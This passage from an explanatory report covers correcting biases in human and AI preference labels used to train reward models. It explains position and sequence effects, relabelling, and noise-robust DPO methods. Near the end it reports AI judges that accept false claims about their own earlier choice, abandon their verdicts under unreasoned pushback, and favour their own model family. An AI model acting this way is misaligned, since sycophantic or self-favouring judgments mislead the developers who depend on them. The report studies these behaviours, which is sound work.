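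Delaying feedback keeps it from influencing the labels raters give before it arrives, but it doesn't protect their memory of how confident they were. Wells and colleagues found that feedback given after two days distorted witnesses' memory about as much as immediate feedback. A stricter policy is to give feedback only on training items, before the real work starts. Raters who misunderstand the task may then repeat the mistake for hundreds of pairs, which is why Le and colleagues favour corrections during the work. A developer could score gold questions silently and send raters back to training only when their accuracy falls. No study described here has compared these policies on preference labels.

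Reviewers should give their own verdict before seeing the first rater's. The best evidence for this is Schroeder and colleagues' tagging experiment, in which workers were much more likely to apply GPT-4's tags if they had seen them. A colleague's label may be less persuasive than an AI's, but it is the same kind of hint. A blind review costs about as much as a new label, so checking a tenth of the pairs adds about 10% to the labelling budget and lets the developer measure how often two people agree independently. Mikhailov and colleagues had one person label each pair and another review the submission, and acknowledge that they therefore can't measure agreement.

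### Removing a position effect from the scores

Even when responses are shown in random order, a large position effect makes them look closer in quality than they are. A developer who recorded the order can correct this by including the position term g in the Bradley-Terry formula during training, then setting it to zero when scoring responses.

In the earlier example with g = 1.5, response A was better by 0.5, but averaging raters' choices over both orders gave a gap of only 0.3. Averaging the log-odds instead (2.0 when A comes first and −1.0 when it comes second) gives the true gap of 0.5. This correction can't restore all the lost information, so even if the developer knows g exactly, estimating the gap with the same precision takes about 1.6 times as many labels as it would without a position effect.

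The calculation requires some variation in the order. If the newer model's response always came first, the developer can estimate only the sum d + g from the labels. To separate d from g, the developer would have to show some pairs again in the opposite order.

Using a single position term, g, also assumes that position affects all pairs in the same way. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) reports that three AI models favoured the first of two good options but the second of two poor ones. If the effect were 0.4 on half the pairs and −0.4 on the other half, the fitted g would be close to zero and would correct almost nothing. Yin and colleagues know of no report of this reversal in people. Human raters do differ from one another, though, and fitting a separate term for each rater requires many more repeated pairs with the order reversed.

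### Rebuilding a ranking from scores given in sequence

Sequence effects are harder to remove because each score may depend on everything the rater saw earlier. Wang and Pananjady correct for them using their formula for circle sizes, in which the r-th smallest of the t circles seen so far receives a score of about r / (t + 1). Their algorithm takes the scores in the order the rater gave them, finds the rank r that best fits each one, and inserts the item at that place in a growing list, moving larger items up.

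Suppose five circles appear in the order smallest, third, fourth, largest, second smallest. The formula gives them scores of 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.33. Sorting the raw scores wrongly puts the last circle below the first. The algorithm instead treats the fifth score, 0.33, as 2/6, meaning "second smallest of the five so far", and inserts the last circle just above the first, which makes the whole ranking correct.

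This works perfectly if raters follow the formula exactly, but real scores contain errors. Wang and Pananjady also proved that if the items come in random order and each score is off by at most δ on a scale from 0 to 1, the algorithm's average error in an item's rank, as a share of the list, is at most a constant multiple of δ. No other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Raw scores have no comparable guarantee for early items. The first item's score is always close to 0.5, so its rank can be badly wrong however careful the rater is.

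These guarantees assume that a true ranking exists, that raters compare each item only with those they have already seen, and that their errors are independent. Real raters usually have expectations from past experience, which the algorithm can represent by adding imaginary items to the start of the list. The more imaginary items it adds, the less it corrects the scores.

The algorithm had mixed results with real people. When the experiment covered all 120 possible orders of the five circles across workers, the raw scores already ranked the circles well and the algorithm over-corrected, especially when it assumed workers had little experience. It outperformed the raw scores in the experiment with two deliberately awkward sequences. With ten circles, it did better when it assumed experience equivalent to five or ten items, but still made large errors when it assumed none.

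To use the correction, developers would have to estimate raters' prior experience, either from items with a known ranking or by finding the value that makes two raters' corrected rankings agree. Wang and Pananjady recommend using the corrected ranking alongside the raw scores, for example to pick out cases to recheck. The method also needs a score for each item, so it doesn't apply directly to choices between two responses. It might suit the separate quality scores that some projects collect, but nobody appears to have tested it on these. It may have little to correct if each rater receives a separately shuffled list.

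### Relabelling a sample and discounting raters

Relabelling a random sample under better conditions can estimate any distortion that those conditions remove. Suppose raters originally chose the longer response in 60% of pairs. New raters then judge 500 of those pairs, picked at random, with balanced positions, a revised question and no hints, and they choose the longer response in 52%. If about a third of individual verdicts change, as in the small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points. At PRIMEAPE's rate, this check would cost $2,500.

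Relabelling a random sample of pairs can show a developer roughly how far the original labels favour longer responses, though not which of the remaining labels are wrong. The sample may be enough to adjust how heavily the reward model weights length, because estimating one number takes far fewer labels than training a new model. It has to be random because relabelling only the pairs that look suspicious would exaggerate how common errors are, even though it would find more of them per dollar.

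Dropping or down-weighting raters is cheaper and works best when the faults are specific to individual raters. If three people always click the first response, dropping them removes their contribution to the position effect. Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, estimates a reliability weight for every rater. Neither approach helps when a misleading phrase affects everyone equally, because all the weights fall together and the bias remains. Dropping raters also discards labels the developer has paid for and sometimes a minority view.

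### Training methods that allow for wrong labels

Instead of changing the labels, a developer can change how the model learns from them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted direct preference optimization (DPO) for data in which a known fraction of labels, ε, has been reversed at random. Ordinary training minimises a "loss", which is small when the model considers the recorded choice probable. Their version also calculates the loss for the opposite choice and subtracts part of it:

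corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice) / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the loss the model would have had with correct labels. In terms of the share of labels for one response, the correction amounts to

corrected share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose raters truly prefer the shorter response in 70 of every 100 comparisons, and 10 labels are then reversed. If the errors are random, about 7 of them change the label from the shorter response to the longer one, and about 3 do the opposite. The observed share for the shorter response is then 66%, and the formula recovers the true share: (0.66 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 70%.

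Now suppose the question's wording moves all 10 labels towards the longer response. The observed share falls from 70% to 60%, and the formula gives (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 62.5%. The error rate is correct, but the formula is designed for errors in both directions, so it recovers only a quarter of the 10-point loss.

| Errors per 100 labels | Observed share preferring the shorter response | Share after correction | True share |
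|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at random | 66% | 70% | 70% |
| 10 towards the longer response | 60% | 62.5% | 70% |
| 25 towards the longer response | 45% | 40% | 70% |

The correction increases the error in the last row. It always moves the share away from 50%, so it strengthens the wrong preference when a bias has reversed the majority.

Even when errors are random, the method's bound on the model's error grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of labels that are wrong. That factor is 1.25 when 10% of labels are wrong and 2.5 when 30% are. Since the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, offsetting those factors takes about 1.6 and 6 times as many labels. Developers rarely know ε. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest testing several values on held-out data, but if those labels share the training labels' bias, a model that copies that bias will score better.

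#### Tests with errors that follow a feature

Simulations by Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, show the same limit. They reversed some labels according to a feature unrelated to the true preference, then measured the overall error in the learned weights and the error in their direction, meaning how much each feature counts relative to the others. The robust method made the model's preferences stronger, which reduced the overall error from 0.666 under ordinary DPO to 0.556, but the direction error was almost unchanged, at 0.592 compared with 0.591. With correct labels, the direction error was 0.153.

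Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, ran a similar test on a language model, using Anthropic's preference data. They reversed labels according to response length so that the data favoured shorter responses. When they reversed at least 20% of the labels, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy preferences, did worse than ordinary DPO. In a test with a different model and dataset, Dr. DPO had performed well with 20% of labels reversed at random.

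Cho and colleagues' own method held up better, though its accuracy still fell as the share of length-based errors grew. At each step of training, it changes the model slightly in the direction that most weakens its preferences on the current batch. It then gives less weight to the pairs on which the model's preference weakens most. Reversed labels were more common among these pairs, although the method isn't designed to identify them.

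#### Looking for individual errors

Other recent methods estimate which labels are wrong. One, by Luo and colleagues, gives each label a weight from 0 to 1. A label with a weight of 1 counts in full, one at 0.5 has no influence, and one at 0 counts as the opposite choice. The model first trains on all the labels. The method then keeps full weight on labels that match the model's predictions, lowers the weight of those the predictions strongly contradict, and trains the model again.

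A single label provides little evidence of its own reliability. Luo and colleagues prove that, even if the true scores are known and a label is equally likely to be intact or reversed, the best possible test for a reversal is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|), where |d| is the size of the score gap. The error rate is 12% for a gap of 2 and 38% for a gap of 0.5, which is not much better than guessing. Position also changes the most choices when the scores are close, and wording and hints probably do too.

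Researchers trained a small language model on UltraFeedback after reversing some labels at random. An AI reward model compared the small model's responses with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels. A win rate of 50% means the two were equally good. PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, estimates whether each label is right, reversed or a tie.

| Training method | No labels reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
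|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Robust DPO, given the true error rate | not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The newer methods coped very well with random errors without finding most of them. Luo and colleagues' method flagged only 30–31% of the reversed labels, along with 11–13% of the unaltered ones, and at least half of its flags were false alarms. Both newer methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been reversed. They may have reduced the influence of errors already in UltraFeedback or improved training for some other reason.

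*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) comes closer to addressing shared bias by letting the chance of an error depend on the content of the pair. In principle, such a method could learn that labels favouring longer responses are less trustworthy. But the labels alone may not be enough to separate a mistaken preference for length from a real one. If 60% of labels favour the shorter response, raters may truly prefer it 60% of the time, or they may prefer it 70% of the time but have answered a misleading question. The relabelled sample helps distinguish these cases because it shows how many labels changed and in which direction. In the worked example, a developer who learned that all 10 errors favoured the longer response could add 10 points back to the shorter response's share.

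### Replacing raters with AI judges

AI judges avoid some of the problems that affect human labelers. They don't get tired, and a developer can start a new conversation for every pair, so earlier items and feedback have no influence. They are still sensitive to the wording of the question and the order of the two responses, and they can give different verdicts on identical input.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same closely matched responses 50 times each, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that task. At least 11 verdicts were needed for their majority to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. Repeating the question can't remove this framing effect,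 because every repeat uses the same wording.

#### Telling a model that it chose the other response

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu also tested whether AI judges would notice a false record of their choice. Fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, each compared 200 pairs from Anthropic's preference data and explained their choices. In the next message, Wu calmly told them that they had preferred the other response and asked why it was better. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

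These models did much better than Wu's human raters, who reported only 9% of swaps, but the models had an easier task. Their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation, while the human raters could no longer see the response they had chosen. When Wu had the models state their first choice without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted significantly more false statements. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected nearly all the false statements without written reasons.

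Open disagreement had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu correctly stated which response the model had chosen, then said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable results, the median model switched its choice 91.4% of the time. A second opinion can be good evidence, but Wu gave no reasons and always favored the response the model had rejected. A developer can avoid this problem by recording the first verdict and ending the conversation. The problem is more serious when AI judges discuss their verdicts or a person reviews them, since the judge may adopt the other party's view.

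#### Position effects in AI judges

Mikhailov and colleagues showed twelve AI judges every pair of responses in both orders. Their position score runs from −1, for a judge that always chooses the second response, to +1, for one that always chooses the first. The table lists six of the twelve judges.

| Judge | Position score | Verdicts unchanged after swapping the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 31.1% |
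| GPT-4o-mini | +0.16 | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 83.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +0.01 | 86.8% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0.00 | 87.4% |

The strongest of the twelve judges had almost no position effect on average, and current models may be steadier still, since none of the twelve is newer than 2025. But order can still affect individual verdicts when the average effect is near zero. Qwen3-32B changed nearly a third of its verdicts when the order was swapped. In about a third of those changes, it chose the same position both times, favoring first and second almost equally often. In the rest, it moved to or from a tie.

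Yin and colleagues found much stronger effects in GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, which were asked to choose between two résumés or two paint colours for a child's room. With randomness set to zero, each model chose the same position at least 98% of the time for every pair of colours. The researchers had picked pairs on which the models had no consistent favourite, so these figures don't represent ordinary comparisons.

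Randomising the order of options isn't always enough to correct an AI judge's bias towards one position. Suppose a model values option A at 5.0 and option B at 5.1, but adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. It will always choose the first option, so balancing the order gives each option half the wins and hides the preference for B. Yin and colleagues recommend making the model's answers more random and asking many times. If the first option's value also varies uniformly by up to 0.4 in either direction, A wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, while B wins 87.5% of the time when it does. B therefore wins 62.5% of all comparisons. In eight of the twelve colour tests, this method revealed a significant preference where the model had previously seemed indifferent.

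#### Errors that judges share

Repeating a question and balancing the order of the responses can't correct a preference that a model judge holds whichever response comes first. In PRIMEAPE, the judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, while the human raters chose it in 60.2%. For overall quality, this gap reached 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long as the other. In nine of twelve tests, judges also favoured responses from their own model family, by 5 to 11 points.

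Combining several judges didn't help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The five best agreed with each other more than they agreed with people, and their majority vote scored slightly below the best single judge. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human rater disagreed. Only one person had labelled each pair, so the human may have been wrong in some of these cases. But in more than half of them, the judges favoured one response where the human saw a tie, which suggests that the judges often pick a winner when people see no difference.

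Asking the judges for reasons didn't reliably improve their agreement with people either. When a judge's verdict differed from the human verdict, readers who saw only the judge's explanation could usually tell which verdict it supported. Like the human raters who justified a choice they had never made, the judges could write a coherent case for the wrong response. A developer who uses them therefore still needs some human labels, collected with the precautions described above, to find out how the judges are biased.
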